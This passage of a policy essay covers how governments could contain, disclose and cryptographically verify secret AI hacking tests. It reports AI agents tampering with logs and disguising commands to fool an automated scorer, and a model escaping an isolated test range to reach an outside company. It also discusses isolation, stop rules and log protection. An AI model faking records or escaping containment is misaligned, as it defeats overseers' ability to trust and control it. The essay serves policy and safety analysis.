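These calls can help only if there is time to make them. If the model had reached a nuclear command network instead of a power company, leaders might have had only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to the American and Chinese security experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that the experts propose putting nuclear systems off limits, keeping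 people in control of serious cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI. A hotline would probably be too slow in the worst case, so it is more important to keep the model from getting out.

### What handling measures would prove

Testers can reduce the chance of an escape and prepare evidence in case one happens. Some measures help with only one of these.

| Handling measure | What it would do in the example | What it could prove to China afterwards |
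|---|---|---|
| An isolated range | Keep the model from getting out | Almost nothing, since the model did get out |
| No real targets | Give an escaped model no real company to look for | That the testers had not chosen this company, if China trusts the target list |
| Preserved logs | Tell the testers within hours what the model touched | That the American account matches the company's own records |
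| Stop rules | End the test as soon as traffic goes to an unapproved address | That the testers ended the intrusion themselves |
| A named duty officer | Put someone in charge on a Friday night | Little, but an early call depends on it |
| Prompt notice | Let the company close the hole | That the Americans gave up access an attacker would want to keep |

Isolation is the most valuable measure and the hardest to guarantee. OpenAI thought its agents were isolated. A secret test may be better isolated than a company's, because governments usually keep classified networks physically separate from the internet. But a range with no outside connection is inconvenient, because staff have to bring in software updates by hand and can't use a model that runs only on its developer's servers. People trying to finish a test make exceptions, as the contractor in the example did.

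A rule against real targets should cover names as well as machines. Testers who want a realistic range may copy a real company's internal documents and web addresses. A model that escaped from such a range might search for the real company, and investigators who found the copied material would reasonably conclude that the company had been the target from the start. Testers can avoid this with little effort by using invented names.

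Testers need to protect logs from the model itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research examined transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. They found that some agents had tried to tamper with logs or had run one command while making it look like another. According to AND Magazine, about 7% of the transcripts reviewed contained such faked commands. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than a person, but the records were still false. Testers should therefore copy all activity, as it happens, to a computer that the model can't reach.

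The American agencies advise discarding test infrastructure after one use. This removes anything the model left behind, but it could also destroy the evidence that an intrusion was accidental. Testers would have to copy the logs first and keep them long enough for a foreign government to discover the intrusion and complain. Australia waited about three months to hear about the intrusion that affected it.

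A Chinese official might also suspect that the Americans had rewritten the logs after the test. To address this, testers could give an outside party a hash of each log as the test runs. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it comes out differently if anyone alters the file. It would reveal nothing about the test, but would show that the log had not changed since the hash was made. It would not show that the log was complete.

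Stop rules work best when they don't depend on someone noticing a problem. In the example, a program that halted the test at the first unapproved connection would have saved 14 hours. According to Tech.co, OpenAI has promised similar measures since the attack, with new tools to stop unsafe work and a system for raising alarms at any hour.

The duty officer needs the authority to make a call before every agency has agreed on it. In the example, the White House is still debating eight hours after the discovery that the victim is Chinese, and by then the Chinese report has already reached China's leaders. The United States could decide in advance what the officer may reveal, such as the time, the address, the fact that the traffic was a mistake and how to block it. None of these details would reveal the test's tasks or results.

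### What notices can do

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the crew of the Russian early-warning radar. On their screens the rocket looked like a missile launched from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device for authorising a launch, for the first time. The rocket landed near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after take-off. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to firing.

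Norway had done what was expected of it, but the notice still failed. A notice about an AI accident could fail in the same way if it stayed at the foreign ministry in Beijing until Monday while engineers at the power company were still looking for the intruder.

Governments routinely give notice of missile tests. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia (originally the Soviet Union) to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. They send the planned date, launch area and impact area through centres staffed day and night. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it gave Washington some warning before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

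Advance notice suits missiles because radar operators can compare what they see with what the other side announced. A rocket that takes off from the right place at the right time and heads for the right patch of ocean is almost certainly the announced one. A hacking test has no path to announce, because it should never leave the range. If the NSA told China it would test a model next week, the power company could not use the notice to identify an intruder. Spies could even break in during the announced week and blame the test.

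For AI tests, the most important notice is the one a government sends after something has gone wrong. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use their missile-notice centres for serious cyber incidents too, and to set up a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin for the same purpose. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the centres to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The message arrived, but the two governments continued to disagree about what Russia had done. A reliable line can therefore get an explanation to the right people quickly, but they may not believe it.

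The United Nations has run a worldwide directory of cyber contact points since 2024. Each participating government can name a diplomat and a technical specialist, and UN staff send test messages to check whether they reply. In the example, the directory would give both countries someone to contact. But joining is voluntary, and a contact has no duty to investigate or answer a question about a secret programme.

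### The US–China channel

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed that the two governments set up a line for AI incidents, shortly after they met in Geneva to discuss AI. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the idea with China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. News of the Australian break-in came out on the second day of the visit, according to The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026).

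War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the September agreement has no means of enforcement or verification and doesn't limit what either side can build. It treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, which can reduce the risk of accidental escalation without changing who is ahead, so the channel could be worth having even between governments that don't trust each other. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), an American participant in a long-running AI dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University described their relationship as one of mutual interest without mutual trust.

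Neither government is known to have defined an incident. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House's announcement did not define one. Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two sides to find a way to define urgent safety concerns. In November, Stephen Wu, an investor, was still asking whether "incident" covered a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

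The definition matters in the example because the power company can't tell whether its intruder is an AI model. If China may use the channel only for AI incidents, its officials might not call, or the Americans might dismiss the call as being about ordinary hacking. Letting either side call on suspicion would avoid this, but it would also bring more false alarms and complaints about ordinary spying.

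The November meetings did not fill these gaps. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 or 11 November that the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a vaguer statement from Xi, that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control,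 according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what these would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On the same trip, he, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

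Even a well-defined channel is useful only if the governments have information to send through it. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, argues that they often won't. No American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. In China, several agencies share oversight of AI, some lack technical skill, and many of the best specialists work at institutes that can't demand a company's internal logs. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the US government might learn of it from the Chinese government.

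The American government would have the logs of a classified test, or could get them from a contractor within hours. It would be harder to get the information from the few people cleared to know about the test to whoever answers the channel. Neither government has said who that is. Bessent's Treasury Department led the American side of the talks, but an official on night duty there may know no more about an NSA test than the person at CISA does.

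## What can a government disclose about a secret test?

A government can use a channel for AI incidents to explain itself after something has gone wrong. It could also disclose some information about its tests beforehand. For example, it could confirm that a test took place without describing it, or publish a score without the questions. Disclosing some details would calm a rival and do little harm, while disclosing others would mostly help hackers.

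### From least to most revealing

| What the government discloses | What it could reassure a rival about | What it gives away | Could an offensive programme say the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That testing exists | That the government is not hiding the whole programme | Almost nothing | Yes, at no cost |
| Purpose and legal limits | That the tests are for protection, and that staff who misuse them break the law | Some freedom to use the results later | The purpose, easily; the limits, only by breaking its own law |
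| The responsible agency | Whether the people in charge also carry out attacks | A target for spies | Yes, by using a civilian agency as a front |
| The kinds of ability tested | That certain frightening abilities are not on the list | What worries the government, and what it isn't watching | Yes, because it would study the same skills |
| Thresholds | That a high score leads to tighter control of the model | A mark for developers to stay just below | Yes, but it would then have to restrict the models |
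| Summary results | How far a good score is from a usable weapon | Which models hack best, and at what price | Partly, though it would want to keep the best results to itself |
| Methods | What the cyber range imitates | How to get the most out of a model | With difficulty, since the methods would have to convince experts |
| Tasks | Exactly what the model had to do | The test itself, and perhaps how intelligence officers break into networks | Only by building a second, false test |

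For its hacking tests, the United States has disclosed most of the first four items and withheld the others. The June order gives a defensive purpose, names the NSA and says that the tests measure cyber skills, but no known public rule confines the results to defence. Of the first four items, only such a rule would be hard for an attacker to copy, because officials who break a law risk prosecution and their own staff may report them. But the Soviet Union broke the germ weapons treaty for years, so a rival will discount a law that nobody can enforce against the security services.

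A list of the abilities tested can reassure other governments by what it leaves out. For example, a nuclear-armed state would most like to hear that nobody is testing models on copies of its command networks.

A tester can describe a threshold without publishing a number. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the level it calls Critical, and listed the protections it had added. It said the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The NSA could publish a similar description of its "covered frontier models", and developers would find it hard to tune a model against it.

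Under the American framework, however, the government also expects early access to any model that crosses the threshold. A foreign official could reply that the threshold picks out the best hacking tools for the NSA. Some Americans would partly agree. An opinion column in Semafor argued that the framework's real use was to give the government a head start, which was worth keeping private because it could help with offensive hacking as well as defence.

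### When openness is dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals keep paying for arms races when equal cuts to their forces would save both sides money and leave the balance between them unchanged. They blame the need for monitoring. An agreement lasts only if each side can see enough of the other's weapons to catch cheating, but a state that can see this much may also learn where the weapons are and how to destroy them.

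Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement is possible only if the least openness that would reveal cheating is no greater than the most openness a state can allow without inviting attack, and that it usually is greater. They find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their count, these arms races make up almost 40% of all the arming in the world over two centuries.

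In Iraq, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors after getting rid of most of his banned weapons, partly because he feared inspections would help the Americans attack him. His fear had some basis, as American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security forces.

For an AI test, *s* depends largely on what the model attacks. When intelligence agencies ran Mythos against sensitive American systems, the results were in effect a list of ways to break into them, which the government could not safely show to anyone. A test on an invented company exposes much less. Testers who may later want to explain their work should therefore run the two kinds of test separately and keep separate records, so that they can describe one without revealing the other.

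A disclosure can also do harm without exposing any weakness. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) warns that if results demonstrate a new way to attack, publishing them could "spur investment in new weapons programmes". It cites the saying that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Someone could also use disclosed test questions to train a model in the dangerous skill.

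Shevlane and colleagues suggest that, until a model is released, developers tell one another only that it has passed certain thresholds, set high enough to hide the details. They had competing companies in mind. A company that learned it was behind might cut corners on safety to catch up, and a government might do the same.

Zhou Hongyi called for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos after Anthropic announced what the model could do. This fits the warning, although Zhou also had products to sell. But a government adds little to the danger by publishing results for a model whose abilities are already public. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported in September that Astra had a 39% success rate on Irregular's hard hacking challenges, up from 17% for an earlier OpenAI model. The British government published its own results for Astra almost three months later. The warning applies more strongly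 to a model that only its developer and testers have seen.

### What testers already publish

Britain tells the public far more than the United States does. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

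Zero Energy imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models had to recover the scrambled form in which Windows stores the password of the research network's chief administrator. The institute gave them only this goal and had not planted a route for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

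The institute also published details that weaken its result or look bad out of context. It had disabled the models' safeguards, switched off one of Windows' protections and left out human defenders. A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models start closer to their goal than the institute had intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute's statement that every run took place with the internet off. A foreign government would want to know this after the escapes earlier in the year.

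This account discloses most of what the table lists, down to the methods. A rival learns that the target was an invented company and that the government used the result to warn British organisations, since the National Cyber Security Centre published advice alongside it. An attacker learns which model to use and what it might cost. The institute had to accept giving attackers that information, but defenders probably gained more from the account than attackers did, because criminals could try the models for themselves.

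Careful testers can still alarm people by accident. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute's belief that the models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared". In context, this seems to mean that the models would score higher with a better set-up, but a suspicious reader could think the institute was admitting that it had hidden more worrying results.

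Britain's openness also depends on the American government. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a September Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give the British institute their newest models until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If even a close ally has to wait, the United States is unlikely to give a rival advance news of an unreleased model.

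Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports tests of how well models can find people from scraps of information and write guidance software for attack drones, a subject that armed forces seldom discuss. One model, Mythos Preview, guessed where 6,000 photographs from the internet were taken, with a median error of 37 kilometres. The best players of GeoGuessr, an online game with a similar task, have a median error of about 151 kilometres. In a simulation of drones chasing a vehicle, software written by another model, Opus 5, hit a parked, brightly coloured car in 80% of launches. Across all nine settings it hit the vehicle in 20% of launches, and no model could reliably hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle.

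Anthropic says it ran the tests to understand misuse of its own service and to show why it needs new filters. It admits that simulations cannot replace test flights. A weapons maker would have little reason to publish the conditions in which its software misses, so this openness is some evidence for Anthropic's stated purpose.

To test whether models could link accounts and sort people into categories of interest, Anthropic generated posts from fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Using real cities was unwise, since Anthropic could have tested the same skill with an invented one. If the NSA had written that test, the Mexican and Indian governments would have asked why it was practising on their citizens.

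A government can disclose some results of a secret test while withholding its methods. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested whether four popular chatbots would help plan an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) says investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. The public report omits their prompts and methods, and its detailed findings don't identify the products. The NSA could describe its own results in much the same way, although foreigners trust auditors more easily because auditors don't conduct hacking operations.

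### The halt at CAISI

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the order on hacking tests, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to a Wall Street Journal story that also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The story relies on unnamed people, who said that the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and that the halt would last while agencies carried out the order. The White House had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about testing models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

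The story links the halt to growing worry about models like Mythos but gives no example of a report that had done harm. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. Others complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power and giving it more money.

The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework, the work that was supposed to explain the halt. Yet the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, also carried by ABC News (2026), reported on 8 November that the centre was still not publishing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, said that decisions with such large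 public consequences should be explained publicly.

The centre kept testing throughout, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The White House had also become less willing to release papers. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

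A struggle between offices is enough to explain all this, and nobody has produced evidence that officials wanted to hide offensive work. But a foreign analyst can see only that CAISI, a civilian body, published its findings and then stopped when the NSA took over the most important tests. That change is more alarming than if CAISI had never published.

### Who runs the tests, and what happens to the flaws

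A government can also change how it organises its tests and disclose the change. The best-known proposals of this kind aim to satisfy people at home, including companies, taxpayers and members of Congress, so their effect abroad must largely be inferred.

Putting a civilian agency in charge lets foreign governments talk to officials who don't carry out cyberattacks. The civilian label alone proves little, since the Soviet biological weapons programme also had a civilian arm. Civilian and intelligence work aren't sharply separated in Britain either. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Britain's institute is still easier to explain to a rival than the NSA, because it has no hacking operations of its own and regularly shares its findings with outsiders.

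Separating the testers from the operators, who carry out attacks, would address the worry more directly. The testers would use separate computers, record everything that left the range, and wait some time before moving to a unit that attacks foreign networks. They would also need a different chief from the operators, the only part of the separation that foreigners could see for themselves.

In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, a review group appointed by President Obama similarly recommended making the NSA's defensive arm a separate agency and giving Cyber Command its own head. Obama kept one head for both the NSA and Cyber Command, and in 2016 the NSA merged its defensive and spying branches. The agency reasonably argued that defenders learn a great deal from colleagues who break into networks. A barrier would deprive AI testers of some of that knowledge. It would also slow the spread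 of testers' skill at directing a model, but the testers themselves would still have that skill.

Any test that uses real software, as Irregular's did, needs rules for reporting the flaws it finds. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, says on its blog that Astra found two previously unknown flaws in pre-release testing and that OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers. The blog is a weak source.

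In 2017 the White House published the rules for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the review that decides which unknown flaws American agencies may keep secret. According to an intelligence report made public in 2025, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. The report did not include the number kept secret, so readers cannot tell whether officials disclosed 39 flaws out of 40, mostly to defend networks, or 39 out of 400 while building a stockpile.

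A government could adopt a stricter rule for AI tests, requiring testers to report every flaw to the software's maker within a fixed time, even if spies could use it. The rule would be convincing because the NSA would lose some useful flaws. Applying it to Chinese software would be awkward, because the makers would have to pass each report on to the Chinese government. But if the United States exempted Chinese products, it would keep the flaws that China fears.

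Outside assessors could check the testers' judgement. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres for this, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and expert staff, and they don't rely on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is meant to catch errors and make the framework more credible to Americans.

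Using assessors from the centres would probably do little to reassure a foreign government. The proposal lists the centres' existing work with the agencies that run the tests as an advantage, but a Chinese official would see one part of the American defence establishment vouching for another. The assessors might still help indirectly, because an offensive purpose would be harder to keep secret if more people knew what the tests involved. Assessors from a neutral country would be more convincing, but they could hardly get access to classified tasks.

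### Proposals for building confidence

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the American military-technology specialists Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested confidence-building measures for military AI. These included strict human control over nuclear launches and an agreement on incidents between autonomous vehicles, modelled on a 1972 agreement that helped American and Soviet warships avoid collisions. They also wanted armed forces to stress the importance of testing, be more open about how they test, and work towards common standards. They were worried about unreliable machines, so they found news of thorough testing reassuring. News of a hacking test can instead alarm other governments, because it shows that the system can hack.

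Two years later OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on such measures for the kind of model behind ChatGPT. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) report the workshop's list, which includes hotlines, published descriptions of models, joint red-teaming, and shared incident reports, datasets and evaluations. They think voluntary measures suit a fast-moving technology because governments can start small and revise or drop them without renegotiating a treaty.

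Shoker and colleagues accept that states dislike revealing what they can do, but argue that safety research is separate from performance research, so rivals can share safety research without revealing performance research. The two are not separate for hacking tests, because the questions that measure the skill can also teach it. Rivals could more safely exchange tests of whether a model obeys its instructions or resists being shut down. Shevlane and colleagues likewise suggest that competing developers rely on results about a model's behaviour rather than its dangerous abilities.

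States have adopted some of these ideas. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on the military use of AI that calls for rigorous testing. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American and British testing institutes have run joint tests with those of several partners, but not with China. Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel in September 2026. None of these measures requires a government to describe a classified evaluation, and no government is known to publish a regular declaration of its AI tests.

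### A one-page yearly declaration

Such a declaration could be modelled on the yearly biological ones and fit on a single page. All the entries below, including the law, are invented.

| Item | Entry for the year |
|---|---|
| Scope | All evaluations of hacking and nuclear ability by any federal agency or contractor. The armed forces also test models for their own operations, which this form does not cover |
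| Purpose and legal limits | To find dangerous abilities before others use them. By law, testers may not pass exploits to units that attack foreign networks, except through the review reported below |
| Agencies | A civilian agency leads; three others take part, including one intelligence agency |
| Tests | 46, of which 17 were secret: 38 of hacking, 8 of nuclear knowledge |
| Models | 21: 15 American, 6 foreign |
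| Changes to models | Safeguards removed in 40 tests; further training to increase a dangerous ability in 3 |
| Targets of hacking tests | Invented organisations in 33; the government's own systems in 5; copies of foreign networks in none |
| Results | Two models crossed the threshold, and their developers restricted access to both |
| Flaws in real software | 212 found: 181 reported to the makers, 19 under review, 12 kept secret |
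| Exploits | Deleted within 90 days, unless a maker needed one to check a repair |
| Incidents | One model reached an outside computer, and the owner heard within six hours |
| Contact | An office open at all hours that may answer questions about any test counted here |

The form omits the most revealing details, including tasks, scores and model names, and a hacker would learn almost nothing from it. It does state what the ranges imitate and what happened to the flaws, the two things a rival would most want to know.

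The form has to state its scope first, because loose wording was one reason the American biological declarations left out secret projects. To fill it in honestly, somebody would have to compile a complete list of the tests, which would be useful in an emergency even if the government never published the form. The sentence about the armed forces is uncomfortable, but Cyber Command has already said publicly that it tests models for attack, so foreigners would not believe a form without that sentence.

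The 12 secret flaws would attract the most attention, but admitting to them would at least give a rival a number to compare from year to year, and give the testing agency a reason to keep it low. A government could instead write "none", or move the flaws to a programme that the form does not cover, but this would work only until someone leaked the truth, and then nobody would believe the other entries.

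A government could publish the page without waiting for its rivals to do the same, because they would learn so little from it. The first edition might contain only the scope, the agencies, the legal limits and the contact. The government could add figures once it had compiled them.

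## Can a rival check that a test is what it is said to be?

A government could easily publish a false yearly declaration. If the United States declared that none of its hacking tests used a copy of a foreign network, a doubtful Chinese official would want verification, meaning evidence that does not depend on trusting the Americans. The obvious evidence is the test itself, but the testers won't show a Chinese inspector their tasks, and the developer won't give the inspector access to its unreleased model.

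So the official needs proof, without seeing the model, the tasks or any secrets they contain, that the Americans ran the test they described for the purpose they gave. Cryptography can already help to prove which tasks the testers ran, on which model and with what result. It can do much less to prove what they did with the model afterwards, and it can't prove why they ran the test.

### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

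Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle warheads, the inspectors need to know that each sealed container holds a real one. A detailed radiation measurement could confirm this, but it would also reveal how the warhead works.

One answer is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, keeps it hidden and shows only a yes or a no. Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, began developing one in 2007. They agreed on a design and built two prototypes, each with a radiation detector and a control unit that showed a green light if fissile material was present and a red one if not. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper on the project, describes the aim as protecting sensitive information while providing enough accurate information for verification.

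Both sides have to trust the device. The inspectors may suspect that the hosts have rigged it to show green every time, and the hosts may suspect that the inspectors have altered it to record the secret measurement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an exercise in which the two teams quarrelled over who should check the equipment. The inspectors had not expected to justify their checks. The hosts wanted an equal say, because a badly handled check could make an honest country fail the inspection. The inspectors found this demand intrusive, and their refusals made the hosts doubt their sincerity.

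Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a method that never records the secret measurement. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

The inspector first needs one warhead that is certainly real, such as one from an in-service missile that the inspector has picked. The host must then show that the other items are identical to it. A machine fires neutrons through each item at a row of detectors, where they make countable bubbles. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector would collect 1,000 bubbles with nothing in the way, but only 300 behind a thick part of the warhead. Before the inspection, the host secretly gives that detector 700 bubbles. If the item is genuine, the neutrons add 300 and the total is 1,000. The other detectors,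 preloaded the same way, also end at about 1,000. The inspector could have predicted this flat pattern, and so learns nothing about the design from it. A fake would leave some detectors with too many bubbles or too few.

A dishonest host could prepare detectors to match a fake. The host therefore has to supply several sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under inspection. With one item and one reference, a cheating host has an even chance of going undetected in each round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

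Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the method on blocks of aluminium and steel instead of warheads. They could confirm an arrangement that matched the reference and pick out arrangements that differed significantly. They also calculated a host's chance of escaping detection. If the host has *n* items, including the reference, and a mismatched item passes with probability *β*, that chance is at most 1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*) in one inspection. With ten items and a *β* of 10%, the limit is 19%, and repeating the inspection reduces it further.

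Two features of this method do not carry over to AI. The detectors contain no electronics, so neither side can tamper with them electronically, but AI models need electronics to run. The method also needs a reference warhead, and there is no agreed example of a defensive AI test to compare a doubtful one against.

### Fixing the tasks in advance

The simplest tool for an AI test is a commitment. Before the test, the testers publish a hash of the tasks, the same kind of short code that could show whether anyone had altered a log. If they later swapped the tasks for more innocent ones, the hash would no longer match. They should add a long random number to each task before computing the hash, because otherwise a rival could guess a task and check it against the published hash.

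A commitment fixes the tasks but doesn't reveal what is in them. To show some of the contents, the testers can commit to each task separately and let the rival pick a few at random to read. Suppose 20 of 200 tasks imitated Chinese networks. Chinese officials would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 20 if they read 10 tasks, and about an 89% chance if they read 20. But if only one task imitated a Chinese network, they would have only a 10% chance of finding it by reading 20.

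The testers have to be willing to reveal any task the rival might pick. That rules out tasks based on real American weaknesses or on the NSA's own methods, which is another reason to keep those tasks separate from tests on invented companies.

### Signing a record of what ran

A commitment does not prove that the testers ran the tasks. To prove that, they need a record they could not have forged. Some processors can set up a protected area, often called an enclave, that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. The hardware holds a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. It uses the key to sign a statement identifying the program the enclave is running, and anyone can check the signature with a public key from the manufacturer.

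*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing system, built on Amazon's enclaves, for developers and auditors who don't trust each other. The developer sends the model encrypted and the auditor does the same with the tasks, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test, releases only an overall score and signs a record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the tasks and the test program. The record goes into a public log. A user can later get evidence that the model answering their questions is the one that received the score.

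The prototype was slow. Schnabl and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to fit the enclave's memory. It produced 1.84 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, while an uncompressed copy on a graphics chip produced 202. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens would take the enclave about 15 hours and the graphics chip about eight minutes.

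| Where the model ran | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 |
| Graphics chip, no enclave | $0.12 |

The enclave itself roughly doubled the price, and the rest of the difference came from not using a graphics chip. Some graphics chips now have protected modes, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a system using them could cost as little as five times as much as an ordinary test. When they wrote, a protected model could not be spread over several such chips, which the largest models would require.

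Hacking tests are also harder to run in an enclave than the lists of questions in this experiment. The model has to attack a network, so the testers would have to either run the whole cyber range on protected machines or have the enclave sign a record of everything that passed between the model and the range.

### Proving a model's output

Zero-knowledge proofs can do part of the same job without special hardware. The tester commits to the model's parameters, runs the model and computes a mathematical proof that a certain output came from those parameters. The rival can check the proof without seeing the parameters.

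The drawback is computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model with 7 billion parameters. Checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. The paper proposes a much faster method, in which the tester commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the numbers along one path through it. The rival can check them in 12.44 milliseconds. The slower method is safer for a secret test, though, because the faster proofs contain some of the model's parameters, and a rival who asked for enough proofs would collect pieces of the model.

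*NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof into one part for each layer of the model, so that many computers can work on it at once. Each part is about 6.9 kilobytes for models up to 768 numbers wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019.

*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) works on larger models, but it proves how a model was trained rather than what it wrote. For models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, making a proof for a 512-token sample took between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. Committing to the parameters took roughly two more minutes per billion, or about half an hour for the largest model. Testers could in principle use such a proof to show what further training they had given a model, which a rival would want to know if the testers had trained it to be more dangerous.

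None of these results comes close to the scale of a secret hacking test. Frontier models probably have far more than 13 billion parameters, though developers don't publish the figure. One attempt on the hardest British range typically lasted 15 hours. For now, protected hardware is the more practical choice.

### From commitment to signed result

Suppose an American agency wants to show China that a hacking test used only invented companies. All the details of this example are invented.

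1. On Monday the testers finish writing 200 tasks. They add a random number to each, hash them separately and publish a single code computed from all 200 hashes.
2. On Tuesday Chinese officials name 20 tasks at random. The testers hand these over with their random numbers. The officials compute the hashes, confirm that the 20 tasks belong to Monday's set and read them. All 20 concern invented companies.
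3. The testers drop those 20 tasks, since China has now read them. They send the other 180 to an enclave in encrypted form, and the developer sends the model.
4. The enclave checks the tasks against Monday's code and runs them. The model solves 63. The enclave signs a record containing Monday's code, the hashes of the model and the test program, and the result, 63 out of 180.
5. The agency publishes the record. Chinese officials check the signature with the chip maker's public key. They also compare the hash of the test program with source code that the agency has published, so they know how the program counts a success.

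If the agency didn't want to reveal the score, the enclave could report only whether it was above the threshold.

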